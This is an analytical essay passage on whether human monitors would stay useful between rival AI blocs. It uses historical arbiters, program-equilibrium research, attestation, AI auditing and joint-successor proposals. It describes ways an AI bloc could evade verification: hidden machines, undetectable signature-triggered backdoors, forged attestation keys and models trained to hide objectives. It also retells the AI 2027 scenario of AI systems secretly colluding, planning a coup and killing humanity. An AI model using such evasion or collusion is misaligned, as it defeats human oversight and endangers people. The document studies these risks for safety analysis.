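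Under French indirect rule, at least one saint served as an elected chief, heading an administrative unit of four villages from 1952 to 1956. Gellner calls this a distortion of the old system, in which saints did not become tribal chiefs. The man hoped to become a permanent official, which required French approval, but Morocco became independent first. His case suggests that an arbiter can survive the arrival of a central power by taking a post under it. Tobolka (2003), in *Gellner and Geertz in Morocco*, attributes the region's slow social change before 1956 to a French policy of preserving Berber customs, so the saints' position after the conquest depended partly on what the French chose to preserve.

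Tobolka reports that the anthropologist Abdellah Hammoudi challenged Gellner's picture in 1974. Hammoudi found more inequality among the tribes than Gellner had described, and chiefs who always came from a few powerful families. He also used historical records to argue that a saint could be an ambitious politician who preached to crowds, raised an army and interfered in struggles over the Moroccan throne. In his view, the saints were part of a ruling class. If he is right, they were much closer to a third bloc than to unarmed arbiters, and the case is better evidence of how third parties acquire power than of how weak ones survive.

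Henry Munson attacked a different part of the theory, Gellner's claim that order among the tribes came partly from groups of similar strength balancing each other. Munson reread the existing studies, interviewed a former research assistant of Gellner's, and concluded that nobody had described a single real conflict that worked this way. In reply, Gellner admitted he had never studied the ordinary tribes systematically, because he had concentrated on the saints, who made up less than 5% of the population. He also conceded that people might make alliances across clan lines more often than he had supposed, but he kept his theory. Tobolka thinks Gellner never convincingly showed that his model described how the tribes behaved. This criticism leaves much of the evidence about arbitration in place, although Gellner did his fieldwork after the conquest and had to reconstruct the earlier system.

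The comparison with AI blocs is weakest on the saints' greatest strength, their sacred status. Tribesmen believed that saints could bring good harvests or cause harm by supernatural means, so they might fear defying one even if he had no soldiers. An AI bloc has no obvious reason to hold human inspectors sacred. The tribes also shared a religion with their arbiters, couldn't outthink them, and couldn't replace them with machines.

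### Genoa's hired outsider

The podestà who governed Genoa from 1194 had soldiers. In *Building a State*, Greif explains how an armed outsider could keep the peace without taking over the city or joining one side. He dates the end of the system to 1339, a little earlier than the adambrown.info summary of his work does.

Genoa's two main clans, the Manecianos and the Carmadinos, shared power peacefully for decades because each was strong enough to deter the other. But this arrangement discouraged them from winning more trading rights abroad, since a richer city would have been more tempting for either clan to seize. After 1154, a threat from Emperor Frederick Barbarossa gave the clans a common enemy, and they expanded Genoa's trade together. Once the threat had receded, they had a much richer city to fight over, and civil war broke out in 1164.

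Thirty years later Emperor Henry VI, Barbarossa's son, wanted Genoa's ships for an attack on Sicily. The Carmadinos refused to contribute, withdrew from the city's government and threatened to set up a rival one. The emperor's representative then proposed an outside governor, and both clans accepted. When the first podestà died during the campaign, the Genoese chose a successor without asking the emperor, and they kept choosing their own after that.

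The podestà was weaker than either clan. Suppose each clan has a strength of 10 and the podestà has 3. A clan that attacks faces the other clan and the podestà, with a combined strength of 13, so it does better to keep the peace. The podestà is too weak to seize the city himself. He also has little reason to conspire with a clan, because after winning it would pay him no more than the cost of fighting him, which would be small. Greif argues that if the wages were high enough, the podestà would do better to stay loyal.

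The arrangement works only while neither clan reaches 14, since the podestà and the other clan together have only 13. The same condition protects the humans in the example based on Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin. Genoa's podestà also had a financial reason to prevent either clan from winning, because a clan that gained control during his term could not credibly promise to pay him. His term was usually one year, which limited what he could gain from a longer rivalry.

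The Genoese supported this balance with strict rules. A council whose members came from different parts of the city chose the podestà, so that neither clan could control the appointment. He and his close relatives couldn't buy property, marry, trade or socialise in Genoa. He moved between districts until the city built him a residence. At the end of his term he had to stay for fifteen days while auditors examined his conduct, and then leave for several years. Other cities also hired podestàs, so a good reputation could lead to another job.

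Greif calculates that Genoa's long-distance trade grew by at least 6% a year between 1191 and 1214, twice the rate of the previous three decades. By 1314 the trade was worth more than 46 times what it had been in 1160.

The podestà restrained the clans but had no incentive to weaken them as institutions. They continued to fortify their houses, recruit supporters and teach their members to take revenge. Feuds became so dangerous that clans asked the pope for permission to build private churches. As the city grew richer, the reward for seizing it increased, but the punishment a podestà could impose remained limited. New families with money and armed followers also upset the old balance. After 1311 Genoa turned at times to stronger rulers, first the king of Germany and later a doge from the city itself. By 1339 the podestà could no longer keep the peace, and Genoa had 39 revolts and civil wars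 over the next two centuries.

The Visconti clan had regained control of Pisa by 1199 and then controlled the office of podestà too. Pisa appointed outsiders as podestà only after a war between the Visconti and their rivals in 1237. A dominant AI bloc might likewise keep human arbiters in place and choose all of them itself.

Greif's explanation is an interpretation, since no surviving rule required the podestà to be weaker than each clan but strong enough to help either of them. Historians have disagreed about how he kept the peace. Vito Vitale saw him mainly as a professional administrator, while Jacques Heers emphasised his military force. Greif answers that the gains from cooperation had already failed to prevent civil war, and an administrator alone would have added little to them. He also argues that a podestà with overwhelming force could have been expected to become a dictator. The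 city's rules fit Greif's theory well, but they might also fit a general wish to prevent corruption.

Human monitors without weapons could not change the outcome of a fight as a podestà could, so a bloc would have less reason to fear them. If humans did control enough force to matter, either bloc might treat them as an enemy. Genoa could keep a podestà's strength roughly steady by limiting how many soldiers he brought, but the strength humans would need between two AI blocs could change with each new generation of chips. A podestà with a good reputation could also seek work in many other cities, while a human monitor who had served the world's only two AI blocs would have no other potential employers.

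### Allies left out of the settlement

The story of the tribe and the two colonising nations resembles real history. The European powers fought each other constantly but still divided much of Africa and Asia between them. In one online version of the argument, a prophet in a Native American tribe notices that the Europeans have laws for keeping peace among themselves. He advises his people to register as a nation, sign treaties and rely on the balance of power, but he is disastrously wrong. On this argument, humans would fare no better among rival AI systems.

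Two cases from North America show what can happen to third parties when a rivalry ends. Britain and France had both courted native leaders with gifts. After Britain conquered French Canada in 1760, its commander, Jeffery Amherst, cut back on the gifts, and anger at his policies contributed to a war in 1763. The treaty that ended the American War of Independence in 1783 transferred land as far as the Mississippi to the United States without mentioning the native nations who lived there, including those who had fought for Britain.

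However, these peoples had fought as allies or tried to defend their homes. Nobody had hired them to inspect the empires' forts or rule on their disputes. They also owned the land that the empires wanted to divide, whereas human monitors might own nothing that the blocs want.

Rival powers have also agreed to leave a weaker country between them. In 1896 Britain and France promised to respect the independence of Siam (modern Thailand), which lay between British Burma and French Indochina, but the promise covered only the central part of the country. Three years earlier, France had forced Siam to give up a large territory.

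## Could AI systems check each other directly?

Two AI blocs could remain rivals and still dismiss their human monitors if each learned to check the other's promises for itself. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI systems will probably have ways of coordinating that they don't share with humans. One AI system might inspect another's mind rather than guess whether the other was about to steal from it. If that proved too hard, AI systems might redesign themselves so that others could see they were trustworthy. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this could be a lot of trouble but think the benefits might be enormous, because many new deals become possible once each side can guarantee that it will keep its word.

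To rely on such an inspection, a bloc would need to know whether the program it inspected is the one its rival is running, what that program will do, and whether the rival has other copies or machines elsewhere. Even if the bloc could read the program's thoughts perfectly, it would learn only the second of these, unless the program also had full information about what the rival has built. Game theorists have mostly studied an easier case, in which each side sees the other's whole program and no other machines exist.

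### Deals between programs that read each other

Suppose the hardware treaty lasts for only one period, so that both blocs arm and get 1 each instead of 3. Now suppose each bloc submits a program to make the choice, and each program can read the other before deciding. In 2004 Tennenholtz called a pair of such programs a "program equilibrium" if neither side could do better by replacing its own.

The simplest example is a program that complies if the other program is an exact copy of itself and otherwise arms. If both blocs submit it, each gets 3. If only one does, the other faces an armed rival and gets at most 1. The two blocs can therefore cooperate without a monitor, a guarantor or the prospect of future dealings.

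This arrangement breaks easily. In an interview with Filan (2026), *49 – Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld points out that one extra space in the code would make the two programs arm against each other. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) makes the same point about an added comment. Two blocs negotiating a treaty could avoid this problem by agreeing on the exact text in advance. But an AI system does far more than play one game, and neither bloc would want to replace its own system with a copy of its rival's.

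*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program that, instead of comparing text, tries to prove that its opponent will comply with it. It complies if it finds a proof and arms otherwise. No opponent can exploit it as long as its logic is sound.

It is less obvious what two of these programs will do when they meet, because each one's choice depends on the other's. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, implies that both will comply. The theorem says that if a logical system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S itself. Let S be the statement that both programs comply. If S were provable, each program could find a proof that the other complies, so each would comply and S would be true. The system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can prove S. Both programs then find the proof and comply. They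 can do so even if they are written in different programming languages. Real programs can't search for proofs forever, but according to Oesterheld, Andrew Critch showed that the method still works if each program checks only proofs up to a fixed, sufficiently large length.

The outcome depends heavily on the exact wording of the rule. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) shows that two programs arm against each other if each complies *unless* it can prove that its rival will arm. This rule sounds more trusting, but Löb's theorem now works in the other direction, and each program finds a proof that the other will arm. Against the more suspicious program, the trusting one complies while its rival arms. Two blocs that each wrote a reasonable-sounding program could therefore end up with no treaty, or with one bloc exploiting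 the other.

Another option is to run the rival's program and copy whatever it does. If both programs try this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this by giving the program a small probability of complying without running its rival. Otherwise, it copies what its rival does against it. If that probability is 5%, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 steps on average. The last program in the chain complies and each earlier one copies that answer, so both blocs comply. Against this program, a bloc that always armed would meet compliance only 5% of the time and would average 1.2, much less than the 3 it could have had by complying.

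*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that programs of this kind also cooperate with programs that search for proofs. But *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) finds that Oesterheld's program works poorly with more than two players. Each program would need to simulate several others, each of which would simulate several more, and the chain might never end. A dozen blocs would need to use a different method or deal with each other in pairs.

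### Experiments with language models

In early contests, programs gained little from reading each other's code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which the top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played at random. Oesterheld remembers an early tournament in which programs searched each other's code for particular words. He thinks the winning program contained those words but defected anyway.

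Language models are much better at reading code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave twelve models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% after they also replaced every other name with gibberish. Newer models would probably do better. But the people who wrote these strategies weren't trying to mislead a reader, as a rival bloc might.

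The remaining errors could affect whether blocs keep the hardware treaty. Suppose that a bloc lets its rival read its code in every period, and that the rival's judgment is correct 84% of the time, both when the bloc complies and when it cheats. This gives a detection rate q of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate f of 0.16. By the earlier formula, a patient bloc with a discount factor of 0.9 complies, because it needs a q of only 0.43. An impatient bloc with a discount factor of 0.6 cheats, because it would need a q of 0.99. Honest blocs would often be falsely accused, and an arbiter would still be useful.

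Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other. They told some copies to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. Each pair played ten matches, and before each new match each copy could read its opponent's previous program and rewrite its own. Only the copies told to deceive often wrote code designed mainly to mislead, but they didn't score much better than their opponents.

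Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated a population in which the more successful types became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, the population could settle on either the honest type or the deceptive type. In a more complicated game of collecting coins on a grid, models that simply maximised their score replaced both. Reading each other's code made cooperation possible but didn't guarantee it.

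Players could also read a description of a strategy instead of its code. Glass wrote nine strategies in ordinary English for a game in which one player either splits a sum with another or takes it all. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the descriptions of both players' strategies and decided what the first player's strategy required. The strategy that shared only with those who would share back ranked first, and the one that always took everything ranked last. Two other models each agreed with at least 78 of the 81 decisions.

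When both strategies are "share only if the other would share with me", sharing and taking are equally consistent with the text. The model chose sharing, and Glass attributes this to the model rather than to the strategies. The model acted as an arbiter, since it interpreted both documents, settled a question they left open and carried out the result. Two blocs that used this method would no longer need a human arbiter, but they would need to agree on a model and on who runs it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) instead proposes that players use language models as approximate interpreters of each other's code.

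Partial knowledge may sometimes be enough. Duclaux and colleagues studied eight hand-written programs that received only a clue about which program they faced. They measured a clue by how much of a program's uncertainty it removed, from 0 for a useless clue to 1 for complete identification. They also varied the programs' caution. At a caution level of 0.8, a program cooperated only if it was at least 80% sure it faced a program it would want to cooperate with.

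With one type of clue and a caution level of 0.8, every simulated population reached full cooperation when the clue removed 48% of the uncertainty, but none did at 47%. Programs with a caution level of 0.5 needed 14%, while programs that required certainty needed complete identification. These thresholds come from toy programs, and some results assume a particular answer to an unsolved problem in logic. If that answer is wrong, full cooperation still appears when programs have a lot of information about each other, but there is no longer a single threshold.

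Duclaux and colleagues call this cooperation collusion because they have in mind AI systems that are used to check each other on humans' behalf. On that view, humans would be safer if the systems knew less about each other. Human monitors between two blocs would have the same interest in keeping each bloc from understanding the other.

In all of these experiments, the researchers made sure that the program or document a player showed actually determined its move, but two blocs would have no researcher to do this.

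### Is this the program that is running?

A bloc could show its rival a harmless program and run a different one. Hardware attestation is meant to prevent this. The manufacturer places a secret key inside each chip. When the machine loads a program, it computes a short fingerprint of the code, which changes if even one character changes, and signs the fingerprint with the key. The rival checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it inspected. The program runs in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, meant to stop even the machine's owner from reading or changing it.

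This protection takes little computing power. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) found that it reduced the output of language models on Nvidia's H100 chips by 4–8%, and by less with larger workloads. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reported a loss of 1–3% on the newer B200 chips with careful configuration, but 30–40% with standard software settings. Asad and Grunseid work for a firm called Confidential.ai. Neither study tested whether the protection could withstand a determined attack by the machine's owner.

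Two blocs should worry about that kind of attack. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing under $1,000, attached to a server's memory, to extract the keys that sign these statements. Anyone with the keys can forge the statements. A cloud customer can hope that the provider's guards will keep attackers away from the machine, but a bloc would own its machines and could attack them for as long as it liked. A bloc that made its own chips could keep copies of the keys. Attestation between blocs might therefore still depend on third parties, with a chipmaker that both blocs trust and seals that somebody inspects.

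Cryptographic proofs do not rely on the chip. A bloc first publishes a commitment, which fixes the details of its model without revealing them. For each answer, it then supplies a mathematical proof that the committed model produced it. The rival can check the proof without seeing the model.

These proofs are still slow to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, although checking the proof took only 2.4 seconds. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that published systems need between about 0.02 and 0.9 seconds to prove each token. The two systems with a reported comparison ran between ten and a thousand times slower than the same computation without a proof.

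At those speeds, one such system would take between ten months and 37 years to prove the 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face attack, even if each transcript held only a million tokens. The agents in that attack also ran on much larger models than most of these systems can handle. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that the method still needs research and development before anyone can use it on the most advanced models. It also concludes that none of the four vendors it studied offers the method.

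Blocs could save money by proving only a sample of their outputs. Each could commit to all its outputs, and the rival could then choose 1% of them at random to be proved. If a bloc had secretly used another model for 500 outputs, there would be a more than 99% chance that at least one of them was checked, but only a 1% chance if it had done so for a single decisive output.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also describes a much faster method that records a computation in a few thousandths of a second. It is faster because it replaces some cryptographic guarantees with an assumption that different computations leave distinguishable traces. That may be good enough for a business customer, but a bloc would have to consider whether a very capable rival could make two different computations leave similar traces.

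### What will the program do?

A bloc gains little from knowing that the right program is running if it can't tell what the program will do. The programs in the game-theory examples are a few lines long, but a large neural network consists of billions of numbers set by training, and nobody wrote down what each one does. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* warns that proving properties of a large neural network's output may be difficult or impossible. Glass considers formal verification of a program written by an adversary "hopeless in practice".

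AI auditors investigate a model to find out whether it has hidden objectives or behaviours. In early 2025 Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams of researchers to discover it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could question the model but not examine its internal workings or training data, failed. Later that year Anthropic gave a similar task to an AI investigator. A single investigation found the hidden objective 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many raised this to 42%. Another Anthropic auditing agent found seven of the ten hidden behaviours that researchers had planted in models.

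In 2026 a set of tests called AuditBench extended this work to 56 models with hidden behaviours that they did not disclose when asked. The AI investigator did best with tools that helped it question a model in varied ways. Tools for examining the model's internal workings sometimes helped, but less. Models that researchers had trained harder to conceal their behaviours were also harder to audit.

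A 42% detection rate would deter the patient bloc in the hardware treaty from cheating if the auditor made few false accusations, but it would not deter the impatient one. A bloc's secrets might also be much harder to find than aims researchers planted for a test. However, two blocs of similar ability could examine each other more reliably than humans could examine either, because oversight becomes less reliable as the gap in ability grows.

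Some hidden behaviour might be impossible for any auditor to find. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that someone who trains a model can add a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the model's behaviour when it receives a special input. Their first method, which works on any model, hides a check for a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce. An auditor who tests the model with ordinary inputs will never trigger the backdoor, because that would require forging a signature. For example, a bloc's AI system might honour a treaty in a billion tests, then break it when it receives a message that only the bloc could write.

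An auditor who could see the model's weights might notice the signature check. The second method hides the backdoor even from someone who has the complete model and its training data, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove this only for certain learning algorithms. Both results rest on standard cryptographic assumptions and concern models that sort inputs into categories. They show that a rival with full access to a model could still miss a backdoor, but not that every large AI system could hide one from such a rival.

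The second method works by tampering with the random numbers used in training, even when the trainer follows an agreed algorithm and uses agreed data. Two blocs could prevent this by choosing the random numbers together and watching the training from the start. In general, it may be easier to trust a system that both sides watched being built than one that already exists. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's suggestion that AI systems might redesign themselves to be trustworthy, and is also part of the appeal of building a joint successor.

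If redesigning an AI system to be readable made it less capable, the first bloc to do so would fall behind, so neither would want to go first. A bloc might instead leave most of its AI system unchanged and hand a single decision, such as whether to switch on new chips, to a short program that both sides can read. The methods of program equilibrium would then apply to that program. But the rest of the AI system could try to get around it, for example by building chips that the program doesn't control.

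### Weights and brain scans

Sceptics can compare reading an AI system's weights to reading a brain scan. A scan that recorded every connection in a politician's brain would contain a lot of information about whether the politician would keep a promise, but no neuroscientist could extract the answer. Perhaps a model's weights would be just as hard to interpret, and AI systems would judge each other mainly by reputation and past behaviour, as people do. Smarter AI systems might be better at reading each other's weights, though those weights might also be more complicated.

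Weights are more useful than a brain scan in one respect, because anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model. A bloc could put a copy of its rival's AI system through a million imaginary treaty disputes and see what it did. This would work much like Oesterheld's simulating program and wouldn't require understanding the weights. However, the copy might detect that it was being tested, or might contain a backdoor that no test would trigger. The original could also learn something the next day that changed its behavior.

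Perfect proof may be unnecessary too. Filan treats the work on proofs as a model of situations where each side has good beliefs about the other, even if those beliefs aren't proofs. He hopes something like Löb's theorem still holds in those situations but isn't sure, and Oesterheld agrees that the mathematics is some distance from how real systems would work.

A bloc might also refuse to let its rival inspect its AI system, because the weights that reveal the system's intentions would reveal its abilities and weaknesses as well. A rival with a copy could practise attacking or deceiving the system. The blocs could put both AI systems and an agreed testing program inside a sealed machine that reported only "pass" or "fail" and then erased everything. But both would have to trust the machine, and neither could safely leave it in the other's building. Humans would be a natural choice to guard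 it, since they wouldn't need to understand anything inside.

### Are there other machines elsewhere?

Even if all these problems were solved, and each bloc could prove exactly what all its declared machines were running and what each program would do, a bloc could still keep undeclared machines in another building. Attestation and cryptographic proofs cover only the computations that someone has chosen to present for checking.

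Copies are even easier to hide than machines. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a memory card smaller than a postage stamp. If a bloc promised to delete a dangerous AI system, no inspection could confirm that it had destroyed every copy. A promise not to *run* the system would be easier to check, because running it requires chips, electricity and cooling, which others may be able to detect.

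A questioner could ask the inspected AI system whether it knew of any hidden machines. If mind-reading worked well enough to reveal a lie, the answer would be useful, and this is the best case for Yudkowsky and Soares's view. But a bloc could keep the system it offered for inspection from knowing about them. A separate group of AI systems could run the hidden site without telling the inspected system, just as a government may keep its own diplomats ignorant of a secret weapons programme.

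The hidden site then becomes the weak point of the treaty. Suppose that direct checks catch 99% of breaches on declared machines, while each bloc's spying has a 30% chance of finding a hidden site. A bloc that wants to cheat will use a hidden site, so the relevant detection rate is still 30%. That is too low for the impatient blocs, so they still need a human monitor to look for hidden sites. Better methods for reading a rival AI's mind would not replace the monitor unless they also revealed hidden sites.

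Sensors could do some of the checking. A power meter could sign its readings so that nobody could alter them later, and satellites could look for new buildings and waste heat. But a sensor measures only what reaches it. An accurate meter on one cable won't register electricity flowing through a second cable, and a camera whose footage is signed with an unbreakable signature can still be pointed at a picture of an empty room. Somebody has to install the sensors in the right places and check that they stay there.

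Robots could inspect a data centre instead of humans, walking round the building and looking behind the racks, perhaps better than a person could. The blocs would first have to agree on whose robots to use, because a machine running one bloc's software inside the other's data centre could map the site's defences or sabotage it. They could limit the robots to simple software that both had inspected, but they would then need to confirm that the robots were running only that software. A human inspector can spy too, but can't copy a data centre's files by looking at them, and the host can search the inspector at the door.

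### Which human jobs would go first?

Direct verification would not replace all of the humans' work at once. The table starts with the jobs that seem easiest to replace.

| Human job | Possible replacement | What the replacement still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two secrets and announcing the result | An agreed program in a protected machine | Hardware that both blocs trust |
| Confirming what a declared machine is running | Attestation or cryptographic proofs | Resistance to attack by the owner, or much cheaper proofs |
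| Interpreting an agreement | An AI judge | A model that neither bloc controls |
| Predicting whether a rival will keep its word | AI auditors and readable designs | A reliable way to understand or test large neural networks |
| Finding undeclared machines | Sensors, satellites and robots | Access to the sites, and trust in whoever installs the equipment |

Humans who witness computations would probably be replaced first, because the methods that could replace them already exist and attestation adds little overhead. The main obstacle is that an owner might tamper with the chips, so humans might keep a smaller job guarding or inspecting the hardware. Arbiters who interpret the wording of an agreement could be replaced soon after, since language models already do this quickly and, in Glass's experiment, mostly agree with each other. Humans would be needed longer in disputes about physical evidence,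 because an AI judge can't rule correctly on a seal or a shipment that nobody has examined.

Neither humans nor AI systems are good at predicting a rival's behaviour. Better predictions would take little work away from humans, since the blocs would be unlikely to hire them for that purpose. They could still end the human role if they made each bloc confident that its rival had no wish to cheat anywhere, including at sites that nobody had found.

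Without such a breakthrough, searching for hidden machines would probably be the last of these jobs that humans lost to AI. It requires someone to enter buildings, follow cables and count chips, and each bloc has reason to keep the other's machines out. Human inspectors would need much less expertise than arbiters, so many people could compete for the job and its pay might be low, even if the whole treaty depended on it.

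## Would a merger or a jointly built successor end the role?

Two rival blocs can always hide machines from each other, so somebody has to keep looking for them. That work would end if there were no longer two blocs. The blocs could design a new AI system together, hand it everything they own and shut themselves down. This joint successor would have no rival to make treaties with, so there would be no treaties to monitor. But the blocs would have to build it while they still distrusted each other, so human monitors might be useful until it was finished.

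### Trading or merging

Companies that want to cooperate can sign contracts or merge. Dai (2008) compared the costs of each in *trade or merge?*, a short mailing-list message. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce their contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. A merged company avoids some of these costs but has higher agency costs, because its managers and staff have their own aims and the owners must supervise them for as long as the company exists.

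Dai suggested that AI systems could merge without this lasting burden. Two systems would build a third that tried to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, which assign each outcome a number reflecting how much an agent wants it. They would then transfer all their information and physical assets to the new system. Each original system would need to check only once, during construction, that the new one would pursue the agreed mixture of aims. Dai thought this would be much easier than verifying what code an existing AI system is running. If he is right, any society of AI systems might merge voluntarily until only one was left.

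Some minds may be unable to merge this way. Dai proposed that they could instead each rewrite themselves to pursue the same combined aims. This would work just as well if someone, such as a trusted third party, could verify and enforce the agreement. While there are many groups, two that want to unite can ask another to be the third party, although it may not want a larger rival. Each union leaves fewer outsiders, and Dai thought the process might stop when only two groups remained, because no third party would be left.

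He didn't discuss whether humans could fill that gap. They would have to confirm that each bloc had really rewritten its aims, which is much harder than counting its chips because a data centre looks the same from the outside before and after the change.

### Building the successor in front of both parents

Dai later developed the idea of a merger into what he called secure joint construction. He adapted a proposal by Tim Freeman for proving which program an AI system runs. To convince bloc B that it runs a particular program, bloc A agrees to replace itself. Both blocs watch the construction of a new machine that runs an agreed program, and A then gives the machine all its resources and shuts down. In a merger, B does the same, so a single machine ends up with both blocs' resources.

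Dai wanted to remove the need for courts. The blocs still have to bargain over what the program should do, but once they have agreed and handed over their resources, they need no outsider to enforce the deal, because the machine running the program controls everything that could be used to break it.

Neither bloc would want to hand over its resources first. Dai proposed writing a fallback into the program. If only A hands over its resources, the machine acts exactly as A would have acted alone. It carries out the compromise only if both blocs hand over their resources, so B gains nothing by holding back. In the hardware treaty, the machine would work like the mediator that follows a published rule, with the same payoffs and the same vulnerability to secret stocks of chips.

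The machine could also enforce an unequal deal. It could toss a coin and, on heads, arm for A while keeping B within the cap. On tails, both would comply. A would expect 4 and B would expect 1.5, which is more than the 1 that B could get alone. So joint construction can make a deal binding, but the blocs would still have to choose which deal to make.

Critics pointed out that somebody must be able to see that the transfer has happened and that nobody can reverse it, including anyone loyal to either parent, such as a separate group of AI systems at a hidden site. Some assets, such as a parent's obligations to outsiders, are also hard to transfer bit by bit. Dai accepted that he was assuming the necessary technology would exist.

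### One system with two sets of aims

The successor also needs a rule for balancing its parents' aims, and an average can have surprising results. Imagine that the blocs give A's aims a weight of 0.6 and B's a weight of 0.4. Let x be the share of all resources that the successor devotes to A's aims. If each bloc's utility is the natural logarithm of its share, extra resources matter less the more it already has. Going from 1% to 2% is worth as much as going from 40% to 80%. The successor then maximises

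0.6 ln x + 0.4 ln(1 − x).

Moving a little more to A adds 0.6/x per unit and subtracts 0.4/(1 − x). These are equal when x is 0.6, so A gets 60% of the resources and B gets 40%.

But a bloc might value every extra unit equally, however much it already has. With the same weights, the successor would maximise

0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.2x.

This is largest when x is 1, so A gets everything. B gets nothing despite its 40% weight, because each unit adds more to the score when it goes to A. If the weights were equal, every split would score the same.

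B would refuse to join on those terms. Dai later decided that cooperative game theory was a better guide than his original method of combining the parents' aims, because only its solutions give each AI system enough reason to merge. The blocs could write a 60–40 split into the program, or tell the successor to use the logarithmic formula whatever their real preferences were.

Even a weak bloc has some bargaining power. In AXRP's interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi, a writer who wants AI systems to have legal property, points out that computers are easier to destroy than land. AI systems about to lose their data centre might blow it up so that there was nothing left to steal.

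A compromise is easier when the blocs want different things. Suppose A values the world's power stations at 10 and the asteroids at 4, and B values them the other way round. With the original weights of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, the power stations count for 6 if A gets them and 1.6 if B does, while the asteroids count for 2.4 if A gets them and 4 if B does. The successor would therefore give the power stations to A and the asteroids to B, rather than everything to A.

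### When the parents disagree about the facts

Fixed weights cause another problem if the parents have different beliefs. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two players who build a machine to act for them both but expect it to observe different things. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates this with a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30.

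If the robot always halves the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. It could instead give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the bet, even though neither cares about the colour.

A robot that always maximises the same weighted sum of their utilities can't offer them this bet. If the weights are fairly equal, it halves the cake whatever its colour. If one person's weight is more than two-thirds, it always gives that person the whole cake. Critch and Russell prove that any fixed weights leave at least one person worse off than the bet does.

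They also prove what an efficient robot must do, where efficient means that no change to its policy could benefit one person without harming the other. It must judge each person's prospects by that person's own beliefs, and multiply each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what the robot then observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's. If the two share the same beliefs, the weights stay fixed. Dai's message had suggested averaging the parents' beliefs, but a robot that did this with the cake would keep the weights fixed and miss the bet.

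The same rule would change the 60–40 split between the blocs. Suppose A thinks a new chip design has an 80% chance of working, B thinks the chance is 20%, and both have logarithmic utilities. If the design works, A's weight becomes 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and B's becomes 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, so A gets about 86% of the resources. If it fails, A gets about 27%. Each bloc expects to do better than under a fixed split, because each expects to win the bet.

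A bloc that predicts badly could lose its influence quickly. If five predictions like this in a row were settled in A's favour, B's share would fall below 0.1%. B would then want to leave the deal, and Critch and Russell note that such contracts help only if the parties are still willing to honour them after the bets are settled. Merging has an advantage over a treaty here, because a parent that has handed over its resources and shut down can't go back on the deal.

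The theorem assumes that each parent knows the other's beliefs and doesn't revise its own in response. Rival blocs might not meet that condition. If A has secretly tested the chip design, it will be very willing to bet on it, and B should wonder why A is so confident.

### Consensus-1

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional forecast with two endings, contains the best-known story about a joint successor. In one ending, the United States and China have filled their arsenals with AI-designed weapons by 2029. Their leading AI systems, Agent-5 and DeepCent-2, secretly pursue aims of their own. They propose a peace deal in which a new system, Consensus-1, will replace them both and serve both countries, and they design it and its hardware together. Under international monitoring, the United States replaces the chips that run Agent-5, and China replaces those that run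 DeepCent-2.

Consensus-1 does replace the two AI systems that designed it, but the promise that it will serve both countries is a sham. It has inherited the two systems' aims and no longer has a rival. In 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

In the other ending, the American system, Safer-4, is loyal to the people who control it. DeepCent-2 secretly offers to betray China in return for a share of outer space. The two AI systems agree on a division, then write a public peace treaty as a decoy. Consensus-1 will enforce both agreements, and this duty will override any later order or attempt to retrain it. Both countries gradually install chips that can run only Consensus-1 and use standard international monitoring to check each other's progress. Humans survive and mostly prosper, although China's government falls in a coup that the AI systems have planned for years.

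The monitors do much the same job in both endings. In either, they could truthfully report that the old chips were gone and the new ones were running. Humans survive in only one ending because the parent systems' goals differ between the two, and the monitors have no way to measure those goals.

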